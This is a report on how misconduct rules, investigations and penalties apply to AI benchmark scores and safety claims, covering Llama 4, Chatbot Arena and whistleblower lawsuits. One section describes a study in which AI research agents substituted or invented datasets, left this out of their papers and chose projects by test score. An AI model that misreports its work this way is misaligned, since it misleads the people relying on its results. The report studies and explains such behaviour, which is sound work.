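# Investigating and penalising misconduct in AI research results and developers' safety claims

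## What counts as research misconduct, and which AI results fall under which rules

Research misconduct is fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research, or in reporting its results. US federal agencies that fund research share this definition, which comes from a government-wide policy that the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in 2000. The policy applies to all fields, including machine learning, but only where the research has federal funding or someone has applied for federal funding. Companies now produce much of the most prominent AI research with their own money, so the policy does not cover that work.

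Most results about AI systems are measurements. Researchers give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, and report the share it gets right. Others rely on that score when they choose a model, fund a project or judge whether a system is dangerous, but few of them can see the logs it was calculated from.

### Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism

*Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, has the most detailed definitions. It governs research supported by the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A team that reports a score for a benchmark it never ran has fabricated a result. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or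 omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Deleting the questions a model failed and presenting the rest as the full benchmark would be falsification.

Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. An AI researcher might copy another group's training code and present the method as new. HHS does not count self-plagiarism, authorship disputes, or stock phrases that describe a common method. Copying code without credit does count. In one case in the National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), a university found that a graduate student had plagiarised two code files and made up results in two sections of a dissertation. NSF funds research across the sciences and engineering, and the inspector general is its independent watchdog.

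### State of mind and proof

Under eCFR's *Title 42*, the US government's online text of its health regulations, reporting a false number is misconduct only if it departs significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community and the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the previous version of the rule required one of these mental states but defined none of them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) now defines all three. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025), which oversees misconduct cases for HHS, confirmed that the new text applies to all institutions from 1 January 2026.

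A person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, and knowingly if they are aware of it. A researcher who edits a log to raise a score does so intentionally. A co-author who sees the edit and submits the paper anyway reports the result knowingly. A person acts recklessly if they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, as when a supervisor hears that a student's logs look doctored and publishes the results without opening the logs.

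AI tools that do research make recklessness harder to judge. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, which carry out a machine learning project from hypothesis to write-up. The agents made up results when experiments went badly, and ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Shah warned that human authors might publish such results without knowing. An author who did not know of the risk is not reckless under HHS's definition, but that defence gets weaker as warnings spread. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said that current tools come with disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. An author who had read one and checked nothing would probably find it hard to claim ignorance.

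The institution or HHS must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the allegation is more likely true than not. This standard is far lower than the criminal one, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The respondent (the accused person) must prove any affirmative defence, also by a preponderance of the evidence, and whoever decides the case must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error.

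The old rule treated a respondent's failure to keep adequate records as evidence of misconduct. The new rule specifies two situations that count as evidence: the respondent deliberately destroyed records after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. Ropes & Gray expects this to cause problems because respondents can now simply deny having any records. HHS replies that institutions may still draw adverse inferences from other facts. The change matters for benchmark scores because the evidence for them is largely run logs and saved model outputs, which a team can easily fail to keep.

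### Honest error and questionable practice

The definition of research misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion. One *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) from the NSF Office of Inspector General concerns an allegation that a researcher had fabricated or falsified a figure in a funding proposal. The researcher acknowledged a labelling error, and the office sent a warning letter about checking data and closed the case. A comparable mistake in AI would be failing to notice that test questions had leaked into the training data.

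Questionable research practices mislead readers but fall short of misconduct, and here the line is much less clear. The usual example is running a model many times and reporting only the best run. Disclosing the number of runs avoids misleading readers, but researchers who don't disclose it have omitted results, which can count as falsification under HHS's definition if the omission leaves the record inaccurate. The practice may still escape a misconduct finding because the rules require a significant departure from accepted practice, which is harder to show when the practice is widespread in the field.

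Meta released the language model Llama 4 in April 2025. Yann LeCun, while leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the model's published benchmark results "were fudged a little bit", as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, a reader who took the scores to describe a single model would have thought it better all round than any of the models tested. This is one departing insider's account, not the finding of an investigation, and LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. Whether the conduct would amount to falsification depends on what Meta told readers about the versions it tested and on what the people involved knew.

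### Capability results and safety claims

The Llama scores are capability results, meaning published findings about what an AI system can do. Researchers publish such results in journals and conference papers, and companies also put them in launch announcements without prior peer review. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, at least three reviewers assess each submission, but they do not normally rerun its experiments. GPTZero, which sells detection software, checked 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Reviewers missed these citations even though each takes minutes to check. Checking an invented score can take weeks, so acceptance at a conference is weak evidence that a paper's numbers are real.

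A safety claim is a developer's public statement about a model's risks, its safeguards or the company's compliance with its own safety rules. Developers make these claims mainly in system cards and safety frameworks. They publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The company's own staff and any outsiders it invites are the first to review these documents, and no editor has to accept them before publication.

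The definition of misconduct fits some safety claims better than others. A statement that a model refused 98 percent of requests for help with building a weapon reports a measurement, which someone could fabricate as they could a test score. But a claim that the company followed its own framework describes the company's behaviour, and it could be false without anyone making up or altering research data.

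### The four tracks a case can take

A suspected false result can go to the journal or conference that published it, to the author's employer, to the funder or to the courts. These bodies can consider it at the same time and reach different conclusions, because each decides a different question.

A journal or conference can reject a submission, publish a correction or an expression of concern (an interim warning to readers), or retract the paper. NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading AI conference, treat invented citations as grounds for rejection or retraction. Conferences can also punish conduct outside the paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning caught about 2 percent of authors using banned AI tools to review other people's work and rejected those authors' own papers, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. Organisers have no power to seize an author's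 logs.

The employer or university decides whether its own employee or student did wrong. A university's investigation can extend beyond work that a federal agency paid for. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2024) describes an allegation covering one NSF-funded paper and four others. The university found intentional fabrication or falsification in all five, revoked the student's degree and asked NSF to end an award early. A university's finding stands even if ORI makes none. A company can also discipline its staff, but it has no federal duty to investigate research it paid for itself. By LeCun's account, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved with the Llama 4 results and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, a management decision that did not establish who had done what.

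The funder decides whether misconduct occurred in work it supported and how to protect public money. For health research, the rules in *Title 42* of the eCFR let the Office of Research Integrity close a case, settle it or make a finding of misconduct. The Department of Health and Human Services can then require a correction or retraction, issue a reprimand, suspend or end a grant, impose supervision, bar the person from advisory roles and try to recover the money. Separate regulations cover debarment, which excludes someone from federal funding for a period.

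NSF is the more likely funder for AI work, because its rule covers all fields of science, engineering, mathematics and education, while HHS defines research in terms of biology, disease and treatment. Under NSF's *45 CFR 689* (2021), the inspector general oversees investigations, the deputy director rules on them and the director hears appeals. Penalties range from a letter of reprimand to debarment. In one recent case, a lead researcher had plagiarised, fabricated and falsified data in nine proposals. NSF debarred the researcher for three years. For six years, it also banned them from reviewing or advising for the agency and required special certifications. Cohen Seglias' *After Misconduct, Debar, Retrain?* reports that the inspector general had recommended those penalties but has since stopped proposing specific sanctions, citing staffing. Paul Thaler, a partner at that law firm, expects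 less transparency but similar outcomes, because NSF always had the final say.

Courts decide whether someone broke the law, and in research cases that law is usually the False Claims Act, the main civil statute against defrauding the federal government. Springmann (2026) explained the act to a House subcommittee on behalf of NSF's inspector general in *Statement of Jennifer A. Springmann*. The government must show that the defendant made a false claim for federal money with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of its falsity, and that the falsehood could have influenced the funding decision. A defendant found liable owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty. A private citizen can bring the suit and share the proceeds. Over ten years, the inspector general's investigations of universities and colleges led to 15 settlements, which recovered nearly $9 million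 for NSF.

Few of these suits are about bad data. Springmann noted that research misconduct in itself leads to violations of the Act only on infrequent or egregious occasions. Another *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) from the NSF Office of Inspector General illustrates why. Investigators confirmed that a published paper contained fabricated or falsified data and that two researchers had cited it to support successful proposals, but concluded that NSF had not significantly relied on the paper in making the awards. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and the office closed the case without further action.

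### Where the federal rules stop

Federal misconduct rules apply to research linked to federal funding. The Office of Research Integrity's *Federal Policies* lists ten departments and agencies, including Defense, NASA and NSF, that have their own rules for the research they support. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2024) requires the alleged act to relate to an NSF proposal, award or review, so misconduct at an institution that receives NSF funds is not enough by itself. HHS likewise ties its rule to PHS support and adds a six-year time limit, which does not apply if respondents keep citing or reusing the disputed material for their own benefit.

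Federal research misconduct rules can apply to companies. HHS counts industrial laboratories as institutions under its rule if they apply for or receive PHS support, and the rule covers the research in even an unsuccessful application. NSF also funds small businesses. Two of them recently agreed to settle False Claims Act cases, one for $152,500 and the other for up to $500,000, though the disputes concerned employment and expenses rather than false results. These rules don't cover a company that pays for its own AI research and never applies for federal support.

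The aims of HHS's rule include protecting public health and safety, the integrity of research, and public money. A false result can harm public health and safety or the integrity of research whoever paid for it, but the rule is limited by funding because the statute authorises HHS to regulate bodies that apply for or receive PHS funds. ORI and NSF's inspector general may refer an allegation outside their remit to a journal, an employer or another agency, but a referral does not oblige a privately funded company to investigate.

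### One false score in three settings

Suppose a model solves 62 percent of the problems on a coding benchmark, and its testers alter the grading log to report 81 percent.

If they are a university group working on an NSF grant and publish the score at a conference, all four tracks are available. The conference can retract the paper. The university must open an inquiry into the allegation, followed by a full investigation if the allegation has substance, and it can dismiss those responsible. NSF's inspector general reviews the university's report and can investigate independently, and NSF can debar the authors. If the group used the 81 in a new proposal, and the figure could have influenced the funding decision, the Justice Department could sue for three times the loss.

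If a company team publishes the same paper at the same conference without federal funding, NSF has no jurisdiction. The company decides whether to investigate, and it has a commercial interest in the higher score. The conference can still retract the paper, but it has to rely on the paper itself and whatever outsiders can reproduce, because the company holds the logs. If one of the authors did their share of the work on a federal grant, that author's university and funder can also investigate.

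In the third setting, the company publishes the score of 81 in a system card instead of a conference paper. There is no paper to retract, and the company decides whether to correct or withdraw the system card. A court could still get involved if the company knowingly used the score to win a federal contract, or if a law on developers' safety statements applied. Otherwise, nobody outside the company has a duty to ask for the grading log or the power to demand it.

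## Testing whether a reported AI result is false

Outsiders can test a suspicious score even when they have no right to see the grading log. They usually collect the materials, rerun the evaluation, look for test questions in the training data, compare the model tested with the model released, count the unreported runs and read the raw outputs, in that order. A result can fail any of these checks for innocent reasons, so investigators have to rule those out before calling it false.

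### Obtaining the materials and rerunning the evaluation

To rerun a test faithfully, investigators need the evaluation code, the exact prompts, the logs of the original run and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The code contains the grading rules, and the logs record what the model answered and how the code graded it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but outsiders can only send questions to a closed model through the company's service, and the company may have changed the model since the original test.

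If a developer won't provide these materials, nobody can confirm the result, but that does not make it false. Companies protect code for commercial reasons, benchmark owners keep questions private so that nobody trains on them, and teams delete old logs to save space.

The materials released with a paper sometimes reveal a problem before anyone reruns the analysis. In *Trust, but Clone the Repo*, the blogger jmersh describes downloading the data behind a 2026 paper that used software to score the tone of news articles. The paper describes a collection running from January 1990 to November 2025, but the articles in the file run only from July 2011 to January 2025. The paper may be giving the dates searched, or the uploaded file may be incomplete.

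Suppose outsiders rerun the coding benchmark from the earlier example and get 62 percent where the company reported 81. They first need to know how much the score varies by chance. If a model solves a share p of n problems, repeated runs have a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of at most √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 problems and a score of 62 percent, that limit is 2.2 points. The 19-point gap is nearly nine times as large, so the two evaluations must have differed in some way other than chance.

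Differences in grading can make a rerun disagree with a reported score even when nobody is at fault. In April 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this raised Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two models Meta had just released, from 36 to 43 on the company's index. The larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, rose only from 49 to 50. Anyone who reran the tests under the earlier, stricter rule would have scored Scout seven points lower.

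The software that runs the model could also explain a lower score. VentureBeat reported that Maverick scored 16 percent in one user's run of 225 coding tasks, well below older models of similar size. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, said that outside services had not yet got their versions working properly. Investigators can check this kind of explanation by asking the developer for its settings and running the test with both those and the outside service's settings. Disagreement over whether outsiders had followed the original method also prolonged the dispute over Google's chip-design paper.

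A rerun that matches the published number is not conclusive either. jmersh describes a case from AutoMat, a Johns Hopkins benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce published findings in materials science. An agent came within 0.0006 of a reported accuracy of 0.89, but it had used a different subset of the data. Investigators therefore need to compare the answers to each question as well as the overall scores.

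### Looking for test questions in the training data

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model's score may come from memorised answers instead of problem solving. Investigators can search the training data for long strings of words from the benchmark. If they don't have the data, they can write new questions of the same kind, or reword the old ones, and see whether the score falls.

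A large fall in score on new questions suggests that the published score overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar problems, although the new questions may simply be harder. Even a confirmed overlap between the benchmark and the training data does not show how it came about. People copy popular benchmarks across the web, so a developer that gathers trillions of words from it can pick them up by accident. A developer that found the overlap and published the score without mentioning it has a much weaker excuse.

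An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly from a Meta researcher, alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of Llama 4's training. VentureBeat described the post as unverified. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". If the allegation were true, one would expect disappointing results on outside tests, but faulty hosting software would produce them too. A search of the training data, which Meta holds, could settle the matter.

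### Comparing the model tested with the model released

A score can be accurate but come from a model that readers cannot get. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their direct comparisons, so a 20-point lead means winning about 53 percent.

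Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The downloadable Maverick was a different version. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed this out within days and noted that Meta had described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality". The experimental version had ranked second, and the downloadable one came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The Decoder cautioned, however, that the differences between neighbouring models were often marginal.

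A mismatch like this shows that the score does not apply to the released product. Developers have ordinary reasons to test prototypes and often adjust a model between testing and release. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's favour that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included "Experimental". But Meta had not told Arena users that the results differed from those of the free model. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also said it was updating its policies.

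A careful reader could tell from Meta's announcement that the score of 1417 came from an experimental version of Maverick. But the sentence that disclosed this also used the score to support a claim that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost. The announcement was therefore misleading even if the score was measured accurately, and is closer to a questionable research practice than to fabrication.

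### Counting the unreported runs

Every measured score combines a model's real ability with some luck, so a developer that tests several variants and publishes only the best score will tend to publish a lucky one.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good. Each score is the true score plus an independent random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard error σ. On average the best score exceeds the true one by σ × e(N), where

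e(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of z. The formula averages over every value the highest of N draws could take.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected inflation in standard errors | Inflation in points if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
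| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first ten or so tries, so an investigator does not need an exact count once it is clear there were dozens. The standard error matters more. Halving it halves the inflation but requires about four times as many votes or questions.

On the coding benchmark, where the standard error is 2.2 points, publishing the best of 27 runs would raise the score by at most about 4 points, which is not enough to turn 62 into 81.

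In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period leading up to the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models. They collected about 5,800 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and used the anonymous models' answers about their own identity to identify which company made each one. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest.

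As an experiment, Cohere also submitted two identical copies of one of its models without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. If Meta's 27 variants were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best one would have gained about 20 points from luck alone.

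LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, since identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. It is also consistent with the researchers' argument, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer choosing among variants of differing quality. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which is inconsistent. LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that the spread determined the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula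 above, this implies a standard error of about 5 points, half the figure from Cohere's experiment. With that standard error, Meta would gain about 10 points from 27 equally good variants.

LMArena also argued that the luck disappears as new visitors vote on the chosen model, and that any larger gain must come from a model that really is better. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes do correct a score over time, but too late for readers of a launch announcement. They also correct only the score of the model on the leaderboard, which in Llama 4's case was not the model people could download.

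On fairness, LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it published scores only for publicly released models. Willison found this disappointing because it did not address what happens to the other scores. He argued that if a company can test dozens of models and withdraw all but the best, the leaderboard rewards gaming and the public loses useful information about how good the company's models usually are.

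Developers normally test many variants and pick the best one. This is innocent if they then measure that variant again on fresh data, or say how many they tried. If they don't disclose the selection, the published score is probably too high, but it may still be a real measurement.

The simple calculation can overstate the inflation on benchmarks with a fixed set of questions. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their errors are correlated and picking the best score benefits less from luck. If the correlation is ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured a correlation of 0.46 in one family of related models, which would reduce the inflation for 27 variants from 2.0 standard errors to about 1.5. When they treated subjects instead of single questions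 as the source of chance variation, the correlation rose to 0.92, which would reduce the inflation to about 0.6. On the Arena, different visitors write different prompts for each variant, so the errors are probably closer to independent.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tested, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants it would take to make a model's lead unconvincing. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be convincing even with no hidden variants. In one of the other three, the lead became unconvincing once they assumed three hidden variants.

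The top score on a leaderboard can be inflated even if every developer submits a single model and reports its result honestly, because the leader among many models is likely to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2 percent was 0.9 points too high, so a drop of about a point on new questions would be expected. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

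Luck is also a poor explanation for Maverick's drop from second place to 32nd. In Cohere's experiments, the leaderboard had roughly one other model for every four points. If the models around Maverick were spaced similarly, 20 points of luck would be worth about five places. The rest of the drop would have to come from real differences between the two versions.

### Reading the raw outputs

The raw outputs can show what those differences were. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder reported that the answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena statistically adjusted for the effect of length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. The outputs suggest that Meta had tuned the model to Arena voters' tastes, not that anyone had invented data, because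 voters had really preferred these answers. The Decoder wrote that other developers probably tuned their models this way too.

For a benchmark with right and wrong answers, investigators can regrade the saved outputs and check whether the total matches the published one. If it doesn't, someone may have altered the published total, but the team may also have saved the wrong file or fixed a grading bug after publication. Timestamps and earlier copies of the log help investigators tell which of these happened.

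Sometimes the published number alone can raise a question. On a 500-problem benchmark, each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a single complete run can score 79.2 percent (396 correct answers) but not 79.3. A team that reported 79.3 might have averaged several runs or excluded some broken problems, and investigators should be able to tell which from its logs.

Signs of manual editing also need careful interpretation, because people type in values by hand both to falsify data and to copy results from one program to another. In the repository for the news-tone paper, jmersh found a score sheet with one column of numbers that mixed plain text, whole numbers and decimals, and concluded that someone had typed the values in by hand.

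### Two automated research systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) shows how much the logs can add. The researchers tested whether two AI research tools, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, broke the rules of good research when working without supervision. They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the underlying language models' training data. The tools had to build a program to determine whether a row of coloured shapes satisfied a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles.

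To find out whether the tools trained on test data, the researchers secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80 or 70 percent, so a much higher score indicated a problem. Each tool did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the expected maximum once, by one point, and its code showed that it had tested on only part of the data. In another run it made up its own dataset, to speed up training or prototyping according to its logs. The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the data in five runs, three of which scored 100 percent. Neither tool had trained on the test data. But neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers mentioned the change of dataset, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too.

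Another experiment tested selective reporting. The researchers took five candidate projects from each of 20 research runs and ranked them from best to worst. They then swapped the test scores so that the project with the best results in training and validation (the data used for choosing between versions) had the worst test score. A tool that followed the normal rule of ignoring test scores when choosing would have picked the same project as before. Over 200 trials, the rate at which Agent Laboratory chose the project originally ranked first fell from 78.5 to 43.5 percent. The AI Scientist's rate fell from 82 to 31.5 percent. After the swap, it chose the project originally ranked last 49 percent of the time, which it had never done before.

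The study supports a narrower account of the tools' misconduct than the one in news coverage such as the *Science* item excerpted by Library Learning Space (2026). The tools replaced datasets, apparently for convenience, and often failed to disclose it. They also strongly tended to select by test score, but the swapped scores were artificial, so the experiment does not show how many of the tools' papers contain inflated results. The researchers found no evidence that the tools deliberately chose flattering measures of success, but Agent Laboratory reported only one of two equally valid measures in all 20 runs where that measure came first in the instructions.

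Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of flaw: badly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused measures and selective reporting. For each kind they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed. They had to plant some of the flaws because the tools had rarely or never produced them. The detector was right 51 percent of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when also given the logs and code. For selective reporting, the share of flawed projects it caught rose from 32 to 67 percent.

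That is a strong argument for requiring logs, but the detector is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. With full access, it caught 78 percent of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound ones. If 100 papers in a batch of 1,000 were flawed, it would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound papers, so more than three quarters of the flagged papers would be sound. It could still help a conference decide which papers a person should read closely.

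### What testing cannot show

Testing a result cannot establish the state of mind required for a finding of misconduct. For example, one researcher might deliberately delete failures from a log, while another's script drops them because of a bug. If both publish a score of 81 percent, anyone who reruns the benchmark will get 62 percent in either case.

The pattern of errors offers some indirect evidence of whether they were deliberate. Honest mistakes should sometimes lower a team's score, so a series of mistakes that all raise it looks suspicious. Such a series may still have an innocent explanation, because people search harder for bugs when a result disappoints them, and the bugs they miss therefore tend to be ones that raise the score. Errors that don't help the author suggest an honest mistake. jmersh found a preprint that described a region as having low education, although that region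 had the highest figure in the preprint's own table. jmersh took this for carelessness, reasoning that someone manipulating the results would have made the story fit the numbers.

Insiders may be able to explain why a result was manipulated, which rerunning the test can't show. In the interview quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun said the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks "to give better results". A fair inquiry would still need to hear from the people who chose the models.

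An investigator needs emails, file histories and interviews to find out what an author knew, including whether they ever opened the logs of an automated research tool. Outsiders usually cannot get this evidence.

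## Reporting a suspicion, and the risks to the person who reports

An outsider who wants someone to investigate a suspicious result has to decide what to allege and whom to tell. Both choices carry some risk, because accused researchers have sued their critics, and employees who question their own company's results can lose their jobs.

### What a usable allegation contains

At institutions with federal health funding, a research integrity officer or another designated official handles complaints. Under *42 C.F.R. § 93.306* (2024), that official must promptly decide whether the alleged conduct would be research misconduct, whether the federal rule covers the work, and whether the allegation is "sufficiently credible and specific" to identify potential evidence. If the allegation meets all three criteria, the institution must open an inquiry.

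In the earlier coding benchmark example, a complaint that the score of 81 percent looks too good would probably fail for lack of detail. A usable complaint would identify the paper and the model version, and include the code, settings and outputs of the rerun that got 62 percent, along with an explanation of why chance or a different grading rule can't account for the gap. It would also list the records that could settle the matter, such as the original grading log, and disclose who funded the work.

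When reporting a suspicion about older work, it helps to mention any recent citations of it by the same researcher. Harvard's misconduct policy generally has a six-year limit, but the university investigated papers from 2012, 2014 and 2015 by Francesca Gino, a behavioural scientist at its business school. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) describes a court filing in which Gino's lawyers said Harvard treated the papers as timely because she had cited them within the six years.

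Complainants are safer if they allege only what they can show, such as a wrong score, and don't guess at the author's intentions. An allegation can still be in good faith if it turns out to be wrong. Hinckley Allen's *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations* explains that complainants act in good faith under the federal rule if they believe the allegation and a reasonable person with the same information could believe it too.

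### Where to send it

Writing to the author is the quickest way to clear up an innocent mistake, such as a mislabelled file, but it also warns a dishonest author. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Confidentiality* (2026) reproduces a rule that institutions must, whenever possible, secure the research records before or at the time they notify the accused researcher. A complainant who contacts the author first alerts them before the institution can secure those records. It makes sense to ask the author about an odd setting or a possible leak of test questions, but not about a log that looks doctored.

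The employer's integrity officer can obtain logs and interview people, but the employer may be reluctant to find against a prominent researcher. Institutions under the federal health rule must take "all reasonable and practical steps" to protect good-faith complainants from retaliation. Complainants still can't count on complete anonymity, because an institution may redact their names during its own proceedings but must give the Office of Research Integrity unredacted documents. A company that pays for its own research has none of these federal duties.

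Journals and conferences can act regardless of who funded the research. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much computer science research, retracted the entire proceedings of one conference, more than 300 papers, after a tip from the leaders of another conference, according to Retraction Watch's *Computer science society creates new research integrity role to address case backlog*. The backlog mentioned in that headline suggests that complainants may have to wait a long time.

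A complaint to the funder reaches someone outside the university, though the university often investigates anyway. When the Office of Research Integrity receives an allegation directly, it can assess the allegation itself or refer it to the institution. If it decides an inquiry is warranted, it forwards the case to the institution or to part of the health department, under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 93.402* (2024). NSF's inspector general, by contrast, can investigate independently.

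Few regulators take complaints about AI results. California lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, other catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A false benchmark score would not qualify. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

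Publishing the evidence warns readers immediately and lets other people check it. It may be the only option with any effect when a company has funded and published the result itself. It is also the option most likely to harm an innocent author and to get the critic sued.

### Two critics in court

Solal Pirelli, a software engineer in Lausanne, noticed in 2022 that papers in some ACM conference proceedings cited Shadi Aljawarneh unusually often, some of them more than 100 times each. Aljawarneh, a computer scientist, had chaired most of the conferences. Pirelli reported the problem to ACM in October 2022, heard nothing, and published a blog post about it in January 2023. Aljawarneh filed a complaint, and in June 2025 a Lausanne court convicted Pirelli of defamation, ruling that his post went beyond criticising the quality of the work and alleged scientific fraud. A former president of EPFL,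 the Swiss university where Pirelli had been a doctoral student, testified in his favour, according to Horizons' *Whistleblower convicted of defamation*.

An appeals court overturned the conviction in January 2026. As Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs* (2026) reports, ACM had told Pirelli in October 2025 that it had found "clear and convincing evidence" of repeated violations by Aljawarneh, and it retracted 38 papers. The court decided this confirmed Pirelli's allegations and ordered Aljawarneh to pay about 27,000 Swiss francs in legal costs. Aljawarneh had 30 days to appeal to Switzerland's highest court.

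Pirelli had reported his suspicion to the publisher first, and he was right, but he bore the burden of proving it in court. The evidence that cleared him came from ACM three years after his first report and four months after his conviction.

Gino's critics waited longer before they went public. Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons write Data Colada, a blog that checks published research. *Our (First?) Day In Court* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2024) says they found evidence of fabricated data in four studies Gino co-authored. They took it to Harvard in 2021 and published it only after the university had investigated and placed her on leave. Gino, who denies misconduct, sued them and Harvard for $25 million in August 2023.

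Judge Myong Joun dismissed every claim against the three bloggers in September 2024 (Baek, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Charges Against Harvard*). He treated Gino as a public figure, which under US defamation law meant she had to prove that the bloggers knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. He also found no plausible evidence that they had conspired with Harvard (Byrne, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*). But in July 2025 a judge ruled that Gino did not have to pay the bloggers' legal expenses (Byrne, 2025, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*). Colleagues and supporters had started a fundraising campaign for them soon after she sued, according to Data Colada's *Lawsuits*.

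Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, and on 2 November 2026 Judge Joun ruled for the university on all eight of her claims without a trial. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that he stressed he was not deciding whether she had committed research misconduct. Gino has asked him to reconsider her breach-of-contract claim. The court has yet to decide Harvard's counterclaim, which alleges that she defamed the university and gave it a falsified dataset in her defence, or its request for sanctions over evidence she allegedly destroyed.

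### How critics win and lose defamation cases

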